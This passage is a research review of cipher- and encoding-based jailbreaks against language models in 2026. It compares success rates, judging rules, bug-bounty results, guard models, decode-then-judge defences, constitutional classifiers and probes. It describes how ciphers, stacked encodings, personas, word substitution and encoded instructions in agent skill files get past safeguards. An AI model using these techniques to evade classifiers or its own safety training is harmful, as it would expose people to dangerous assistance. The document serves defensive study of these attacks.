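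### Fixed encodings against Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and later added Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. Opus 4.8 was its newest Opus model when Fable 5 was released.

The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. For one kind, Franco applied six fixed h4rm3l programs once to each request, without h4rm3l's automatic search for good combinations. The programs included Base64, character ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, example exchanges, a role-play persona and framing the request as an encyclopedia article.

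In the other three attacks, a second model rewrote the request. The persuasion attack rewrote it once, without using the target's reply. PAIR kept revising a prompt in response to refusals, and TAP tried several revisions at a time and dropped the weaker ones.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (part of the request list) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
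| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed h4rm3l programs | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The h4rm3l programs succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts on each model. Franco pools the results of the six programs, only some of which are encodings. Even if a single encoding had produced every success, it would have worked on only 1% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5.

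This is good evidence that a single familiar encoding is now a weak attack on these two models. Each program ran separately, so the study did not test stacking. It also did not measure decoding or send harmless encoded requests, so the models may have recognised the harm or may have refused anything in those formats.

#### The five-judge rule

An automated scorer first flagged replies that looked harmful. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged reply: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five called the reply harmful. Gemini called only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, compared with 58–67% for the others, so a reply usually counted only if all four other judges called it harmful.

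The success rates of the rewriting attacks depend a good deal on how many judges must agree. For TAP and persuasion combined, the rate on Opus 4.8 is 5.8% under Franco's rule, but it would be 10.4% if one vote were enough and 1.4% if the judges had to be unanimous.

The panel's review matters much less for the h4rm3l programs. The study's totals imply that the scorer flagged only about 160 of the 93,912 h4rm3l attempts on the two models, and the panel confirmed 97 of those. Counting every flagged attempt as a success would still leave the rate below 0.2%. However, the panel never saw replies that the scorer missed, and a scorer might overlook a harmful answer written in code.

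Empty replies can also make a model look more resistant. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the TAP and persuasion prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. TAP succeeded on 9.7% of the prompts that Fable 5 answered and 10.1% of those that Opus 4.8 answered. Empty replies cannot explain the h4rm3l result, because even if Fable 5 had returned empty replies to half of those prompts, the success rate on the rest would be under 0.1%.

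#### Newer and larger models

Fable 5.1 was less resistant than Fable 5 to TAP and persuasion attacks. Their combined success rate fell from 5.8% on Opus 4.8 to 2.7% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Most of the rise came from persuasion. Part of the rise may be due to the newer attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1. Without h4rm3l results for Fable 5.1, it is unclear whether resistance to encodings also fell.

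Encodings may still help to jailbreak open-weight models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 of them, released up to December 2025. Of 56 jailbreak techniques, the most effective were role-play, injected instructions and automatically optimised strings of text. But attacks involving Base64 multiplied the success rate on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking by 4.4. Two combinations of Base64 with other techniques, similar to those that Wei and colleagues built in 2023, multiplied it by 4.1 on GPT-OSS-20B. Both models were among the three safest overall, so these increases started from low success rates.

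Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and safety. Larger models were more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, but less vulnerable in the Gemma family. These comparisons combine the results for all the attacks, so they do not show how size affects resistance to encodings.

### New ciphers taught in the prompt

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested letter-substitution ciphers that the models had to learn from the prompt, much as in bijection learning. The table gives success rates over five samples each, with the models' reasoning switched off.

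| Model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cipher | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cipher | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | Cipher | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cipher | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cipher with a known multi-message jailbreak | 100% |

Of these models, only GPT-5.5 was released in 2026. Rates based on five samples are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 48% to 100% for five successes out of five, and about 1% to 72% for one out of five. The samples cover only a few requests, so the true rates over a broad list such as HarmBench could be quite different.

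Three older or smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, did not refuse, but their replies were vague or unreadable and none counted as a success. Rivasseau concludes that the attack became possible only once models could converse in a new cipher. Similarly, Base64 attacks failed against GPT-3.5 in 2023 because it did not understand the encoding well enough.

GPT-5.5 was able to converse in the cipher, but it usually refused the harmful request, writing its refusal in the same cipher. The refusals were longer than usual and often offered related information, which Rivasseau interprets as a sign of weakened safety training. Even so, if a gap in safety training were all that mattered, the model should have refused less often in a code it had just learned.

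Refusals also depended on the difficulty of the cipher. Models refused when it changed few letters and stopped refusing once it changed enough of them, though the threshold varied between models. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. Both computational overload and mismatched generalization could explain it.

### Why the two studies differ

Franco and Rivasseau differ most obviously in the models they tested. Franco tested none of the four on which Rivasseau reports successes, and neither ran the other's attack. Anthropic may have improved its safety training between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.8, in which case taught ciphers might also fail on Opus 4.8.

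Reasoning may matter as much as the model version. Rivasseau switched reasoning off because the models otherwise decoded the request into plain English and then refused it. Users cannot switch reasoning off in Fable 5, so Rivasseau expects most Claude models from that generation onwards to resist the attack, though this prediction is untested.

In earlier tests, however, reasoning made stacked ciphers more successful against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps an attacker when decoding is the main obstacle and helps the model refuse once decoding is easy. Results on open models are also mixed. On one list of requests that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe final answers 13.3% of the time with reasoning and 7.0% without it.

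The ciphers also differed in familiarity. Base64 has appeared in published attacks since 2023, so developers have had years to train models to refuse harmful requests written in it. They cannot train on every letter substitution, because there are about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Mismatched generalization therefore predicts a low success rate for attacks that use Base64 and a higher one for attacks that use a new substitution, as the two studies found. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also used different models and reasoning settings.

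Rivasseau had another advantage in adapting the method to each model, and designed the code used on Sonnet 4.5 around one particular request. Franco used the same six programs throughout, with one attempt per program. If each attempt succeeded independently at the 0.17% rate found on Opus 4.8, 100 attempts per request would succeed at least once for about 16% of the requests. The true figure would probably be much lower, because a model that refuses a request in Base64 once will usually refuse it again. An attack such as MetaCipher, which changes the cipher after each failure, would be a better test of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

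Differences in scoring explain only a small part of the gap. Rivasseau counts short and often unfinished answers from Sonnet 4.5 as successes, and a strict panel might have rejected some of them. But Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave detailed answers, which the panel would probably have accepted. By June 2026, Gemini's answers had become shorter and less detailed.

Extra safeguards probably explain some of Fable 5's results. Anthropic releases it with classifiers that detect cybersecurity and biology requests. Franco says that the study does not model production safeguards, but these classifiers could have caused some of the empty replies. On Opus 4.8, 21 of the 80 h4rm3l successes involved cybersecurity, while on Fable 5 none of the 17 did. But h4rm3l succeeded only three times on Opus 4.8 on requests about fraud and other economic crime, which these classifiers do not target, so the model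 itself seems to refuse most such prompts.

Chen, Chen and Yu hid harmful instructions in skill files and found that simple ciphers can still work on 2026 models when the instruction does not come from the user. An agent following what looks like legitimate guidance may be less likely to treat encoded text as suspicious than a chatbot that receives it from a stranger. Franco's low rates should therefore not be applied to agents that read files from others.

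Researchers could separate these explanations by sending the same requests to Opus 4.8 in Base64 and in a newly taught cipher, with reasoning on and off, and having the same panel judge every reply.

### What outside testers submit

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses, show which attacks skilled people choose when they can use any method. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic studied 28 jailbreaks in May 2026. Fifteen came from the company's bug bounty and five from expert testers at the British and American AI safety institutes.

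Fourteen of these 20 attacks used ciphers, and 11 of the 14 added something else, such as a persona, injected instructions or a disguised form of answer. Only two of the five cipher attacks from academic papers did. Skilled attackers therefore seem to treat a cipher as one component of an attack. But the researchers chose the 28 jailbreaks to cover a wide range of techniques, so they are not a random sample of submissions.

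Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The classifier caught most of the attacks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers often got past it, but they considerably reduced the model's capability. Among the attacks that reduced capability only a little, the one that evaded the classifier most reliably was not a cipher. The test counts any exchange that the classifier does not block as an evasion, even if the model refused or misunderstood the request, so the evasion rates may overstate how often an attacker would get a harmful answer.

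This is relevant to Rivasseau's claim that ciphers get past commercial classifiers. Zhu and colleagues list three models as protected by this classifier, and Sonnet 4, the Claude model that gave the fullest answers, is not one of them. Sonnet 4.5 is, but Rivasseau's published example on that model concerned explosives, not biology, so the classifier may have let it through because of its subject rather than the cipher.

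Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a later bounty focused on cybersecurity, which drew about 100,000 attempts by early June on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all tasks, and only two that worked on a specific task. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, so the contests probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

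The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success, finding a jailbreak that worked on single cybersecurity questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic does not break these results down by technique, so they cannot be used to compare encodings with other methods.

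### What the system cards measure

Developers' own safety tests of 2026 models provide little information about encodings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models wrote the prompts, and half came from a model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards and reports high refusal rates for Astra, but it groups the results by subject rather than by type of jailbreak.

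OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are the prompts described in the system card, the comparison is biased in Astra's favour, because the attackers wrote them to defeat earlier models. OpenAI says that Astra also improved on earlier models in a second test, in which an attacker can adapt over several messages and the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

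Anthropic's main test of harmful requests covers seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the share of replies that did not help with the harm, both for the model alone and on Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

| Model | Model alone | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% |
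| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% |

The newest model did worst without the system prompt. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between that model and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where the newest model often refused the explicit request but then gave detailed advice on reducing harm.

These scores pool all seven languages, which could hide a large weakness in one of them. If each language had the same number of requests, Fable 5.1's 94.7% could mean 97% in six languages and 81% in the seventh. All seven are major languages, whereas the largest failures in earlier studies came from languages with far less training text, such as Yoruba and Bashkir. The requests are direct and in ordinary language, so the results do not show what happens when an attacker adds a cipher to a translation.

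## Trials of defences

Safety-capability parity implies that a guard model should protect better as its ability to read encoded text approaches that of the model it guards. Huang and colleagues tested guards of three strengths in 2024 and found that equal ability was not enough.

### Guards weaker than the model and equal to it

Huang and colleagues tested two guards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked the conversation before Sonnet replied, and the other checked it afterwards. Both were general-purpose models instructed to flag unsafe content, and their input included the earlier messages that taught Sonnet the code. The attack encoded both requests and replies in the code that had worked best on Sonnet. The researchers made six attempts at each HarmBench request and one at each of 100 harmless requests.

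| Model used as guard | Attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

The Haiku guard stopped nearly every attack, but probably not because it detected harm. If all requests were equally hard, the unguarded success rate would correspond to a 20% chance of success per attempt. A guard that blocked 96% of conversations at random would cut this to under 1% per attempt, or about 5% over six attempts. By the same calculation, random blocking would account for about five points of the nine-point drop in the success rate with the GPT-4o-mini guard.

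The Sonnet guard is the direct test of parity, because it could read the code as well as the model it protected could. It blocked no harmless requests, but it stopped only about a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, again assuming equal difficulty. The true share could be higher, because a request that succeeds on most attempts can still succeed when the guard blocks many of them.

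A guard has to decode a request and recognise that it is harmful. Parity with the protected model provides only the first ability. The Sonnet guard may have shared the protected model's gap in safety training. Overload is a less plausible explanation, since the guard does not have to compose an answer and should have more capacity to spare. The guard may also have been able to decode the text fully but given a verdict without doing so.

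The Sonnet guards tripled the number of model calls for this small improvement. Huang and colleagues did not test a guard more capable than Sonnet, so greater capability might still help.

### Decoding a request before judging it

*Blind, Not Weak* separates decoding from judging. Its defence protects models that accept both text and images:

1. The protected model transcribes any text in an image.
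2. It restates the request in one or two plain English sentences, under instructions not to answer it.
3. A guard judges the restatement and blocks the request if it looks harmful.
4. In a stricter version, the guard also judges the text from before the restatement, and blocks the request if either looks harmful.
5. If the request passes, the protected model answers the original.

The researchers disguised 100 HarmBench requests in eleven ways. Five were text encodings (set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and a code-completion task), and six put the request in an image. To measure how much the defences hindered ordinary users, they also sent borderline but harmless prompts as text and as images. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A request counts as broken if any of the eleven disguises worked.

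| Guard | Requests broken: guard alone → decoding → stricter version | Harmless prompts refused: guard alone → decoding → stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% → 68% → 43% | 48% → 62% → 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% → 68% → 50% | 49% → 62% → 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% → 71% → 63% | 65% → 59% → 85% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66% → 78% → 49% | 29% → 33% → 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% → 81% → 58% | 44% → 47% → 62% |

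Without any defence, the attacks succeeded on 89% of requests and the model refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Decoding alone helped three of the five guards and made the other two worse. The stricter version helped all five, but four of them refused most of the harmless prompts. The fifth, LlamaGuard-3, refused far fewer, but the attacks still succeeded on about half the requests.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of guard, model and defence. None both kept the attackers' success rate to 40% or less and refused under 70% of the harmless prompts. Refusal rates on everyday requests would probably be much lower, because the harmless prompts were chosen to sound alarming. The decoding step roughly doubled the time and the number of calls to the protected model, compared with a guard alone.

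#### Eleven encodings against one

With LlamaGuard-3 alone, the average disguise succeeded on 17% of requests, but at least one of the eleven succeeded on 66%. Across the five guards, the success rate for at least one disguise was 3.9 to 4.7 times the average rate for a single disguise. As in the earlier experiments with several ciphers, different disguises worked on different requests, but their successes overlapped more than they would by chance. If the successes had been independent, at least one disguise would have worked on about 89% of requests.

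Averages can therefore make a defence look much better than it is. With Qwen3Guard and decoding, the average disguise succeeded on only 10% of requests, but at least one disguise worked on 68% of requests. Another defence, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases a prompt several times and takes a majority vote. Doubling the number of paraphrases lowered the average success rate from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of requests broken by at least one disguise went from 81% to 83%, a difference small enough to be chance.

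SemanticSmooth nevertheless cut the success rate of code attacks from 59% to 2%, apparently because a summary of a program no longer assembles the hidden request. Combining it with the decoding defence reduced the share of broken requests to 30%, the lowest in the study, but the system refused 84% of harmless prompts. The researchers tried this combination on only one guard and one model.

#### When the decoder fails

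Decoding worked well against mathematical rewrites. With WildGuard, it cut the success rate of set theory attacks from 12% to 1% and of formal logic attacks from 14% to 4%. It did not reduce the success rate of code attacks, which stayed at about 45%. The model's restatement usually described a programming task and left out the request hidden in it. The model then completed the program and answered the hidden request.

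Decoding removed a cue that helped LlamaGuard-3 detect harmful prompts. It blocked 94% of harmful code prompts in their original form but only 21% of the restatements, so the code attack's success rate rose from 2% to 49%. But some of its strength on the original prompts came from reacting to the code format itself, as it also flagged 61% of harmless requests written as code, compared with 10% in plain text.

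None of the decoder's restatements of Base64 prompts conveyed the original request, although the encoding loses no information. This failure did little harm because the same model also had to answer the request, and the Base64 attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. An unfamiliar encoding weakens this defence mainly when the answering model can use text that the decoding step cannot recover.

None of the eleven attacks stacks one text encoding on another, but the design suggests that stacking could hinder the guard, because the decoder runs only once. If the decoder removes only the outer layer from the earlier ROT13 and leetspeak example, the guard receives "F33d th3 c4t 4t n00n". A guard may still be able to read that, but several remaining layers would be harder. Running the decoder until the text stops changing would help, but it would require roughly one extra call per layer.

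A simple calculation shows how much the decoder's ability matters. Suppose a guard blocks every harmful request that reaches it in plain text and misses the rest. If the decoder recovers a request with probability D, and the answering model independently recovers it with probability T, then

share that passes the guard and is still understood = T × (1 − D).

The invented example for the two-factor model had a stronger reader, which decoded each layer with probability 0.98, and a weaker one, with probability 0.80. With three layers, the formula gives these results:

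| Decoder | Answering model | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 25% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 6% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 46% |

Better decoding now makes the system safer, as long as the defence improves along with the model. The worst case is a strong model behind a weak decoder, which safety-capability parity is meant to prevent. These shares are upper limits on attack success, since the model might still refuse, and they assume that the two recoveries fail independently. In practice, a cipher that defeats one may also defeat the other, which would lower the exposure.

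The one direct test of a better decoder did not show the expected gain. The researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter decoder with Llama-3.3-70B and repeated nine of the attacks, leaving out code. Attack success on text encodings rose from 9% to 16% with WildGuard and from 14% to 25% with GuardReasoner-VL. Attack success on images fell, and neither overall change was statistically significant. A larger model may understand the request better but still lose important details when compressing it into a sentence or two.

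A safety-trained decoder might also decline to decode harmful text, leaving the guard no decoded text to check. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts in a Caesar cipher but only 64% of harmful instructions. For Morse code, the figures were 95% and 61%. GPT-4o decoded 86% of both kinds of text in Morse code, so the problem varies between models. Llama-3.3-70B restated all 40 harmful prompts in a preliminary check. A system could treat a refusal to decode as a reason to block the request.

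### Training a model to reason about safety

Instead of adding a guard, developers can train the model to decode a request and check it against a written policy before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this method, which the company used on its o-series reasoning models.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety policies in the system prompt and has the model produce reasoning and answers that refer to them. A second model, which can see the policies, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policies from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples so that it learns to recall the policies unaided. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that the second model rates as following the policies.

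OpenAI illustrates the result with a prompt to o1 containing a ROT13 request for help hiding payments from the police and an instruction not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request letter by letter, identifies the encoding as an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses. o1 can recognise the request and refuse it because it can read ROT13, the same ability that made earlier models vulnerable.

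OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. It says the training generalised strongly to safety situations unlike those it covered, and presents these results as an example of greater capability improving safety. But the jailbreak score combines many techniques, so it does not show how well o1 resists encodings in particular. One refused ROT13 request is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model trained specifically on ROT13 attacks would refuse it too.

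Tests by Nguyen and colleagues on o4-mini, a later model in the series, suggest that the protection only partly carries over to ciphers. The model resisted most requests in any one cipher, but most requests succeeded in at least one of the nine ciphers.

Even after decoding a request correctly, a model can reason its way to answering it, for instance by assuming that the user is a security professional. This may help explain why reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to stacked ciphers but helped the newer models that Rivasseau tested to refuse. A model's learned response to the decoded text probably matters as much as having the text available.

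Training another model to copy this behaviour can leave that model's old weaknesses in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after such training to the base model.

### Training on encoded and translated examples

The simplest remedy for a gap in safety training is to add the missing kinds of input. OpenAI probably did this for Base64 in 2023. But an attacker can switch to another encoding, so the value of the method depends on whether a model trained on some encodings also refuses harmful requests in others.

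BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small project on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which safety training carried over to other languages better when the examples included translated reasoning as well as translated prompts. The suggested explanation is that reasoning models tend to think in the language of the prompt, so a model trained only on English reasoning has to apply its safety training in a language in which it has not practised doing so. The same could be true of a model that has to reason in a cipher, though most models can switch to plain English once they have decoded a request.

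Training models on refusals can also backfire. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. They wanted to prevent jailbreaks in languages other than English, but the training made the models less safe. Imitation may have transferred poorly partly because a refusal shows a model what to say but not how to recognise the harm.

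To test a defence against ciphers, researchers could train a model on several encodings, then measure how often it refuses harmful requests in unfamiliar encodings and in stacked combinations of the familiar ones. If the model refused requests in each familiar encoding but answered them when two were stacked, developers would have to cover combinations as well as individual ciphers. The test would also need harmless encoded requests as a control.

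### Judging the answer as well as the request

Models often answer disguised requests in plain language. If an attacker writes a request in Morse code and the model replies in English, a classifier can check the reply without decoding the Morse code. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check replies as well as requests, so they can catch an attack that the check on the request missed.

Anthropic introduced the system in 2025. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models use the list to generate harmful and harmless examples, then rewrite them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier scores each answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful one partway through.

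In Anthropic's automated test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. *Blind, Not Weak* found far more false refusals, but it used prompts chosen to provoke them, so the two figures are not comparable. The classifiers also cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly weapons capable of mass casualties, while the guards in that study had to judge all kinds of harmful requests.

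Encoded answers weaken this defence because the second classifier then has the same difficulty reading encoded text as the first. Milder disguises, such as word substitution, can also work. If a prompt tells the model to write "sand" whenever it means flour, a bread recipe read without the prompt looks like building advice. Anthropic's successor system, from January 2026, addresses this by judging each answer together with the conversation that led to it, so the classifier can see how the answer was disguised.

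Giving a guard the key does not ensure that it will use it. The guards that Huang and colleagues built from Sonnet also received the whole conversation, including the lessons in the code, but missed most of the attacks. Those guards were general-purpose models following a prompt, and classifiers trained on disguised exchanges may do better. Anthropic's deployed classifier caught most but not all of the bug-bounty ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested.

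The 2026 system saves money by checking all traffic with a cheap first stage and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports that this costs about a fortieth as much as running its full exchange classifier on everything, and that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. The system also uses probes that read the protected model's activations.

Probes are another way for a defence to match the protected model's ability to decode text. A separate guard has to decode the text itself, but a probe can use whatever the protected model has already worked out, so its information should improve as the model does. The probe still depends on the model representing the harm in a form the probe can detect. In Frank's three small models, a cipher greatly weakened the signal that normally leads to refusal, and a probe trained on plain text could miss encoded harm for the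 same reason. Training probes on encoded exchanges might correct this, but only if the model can read the encoding.
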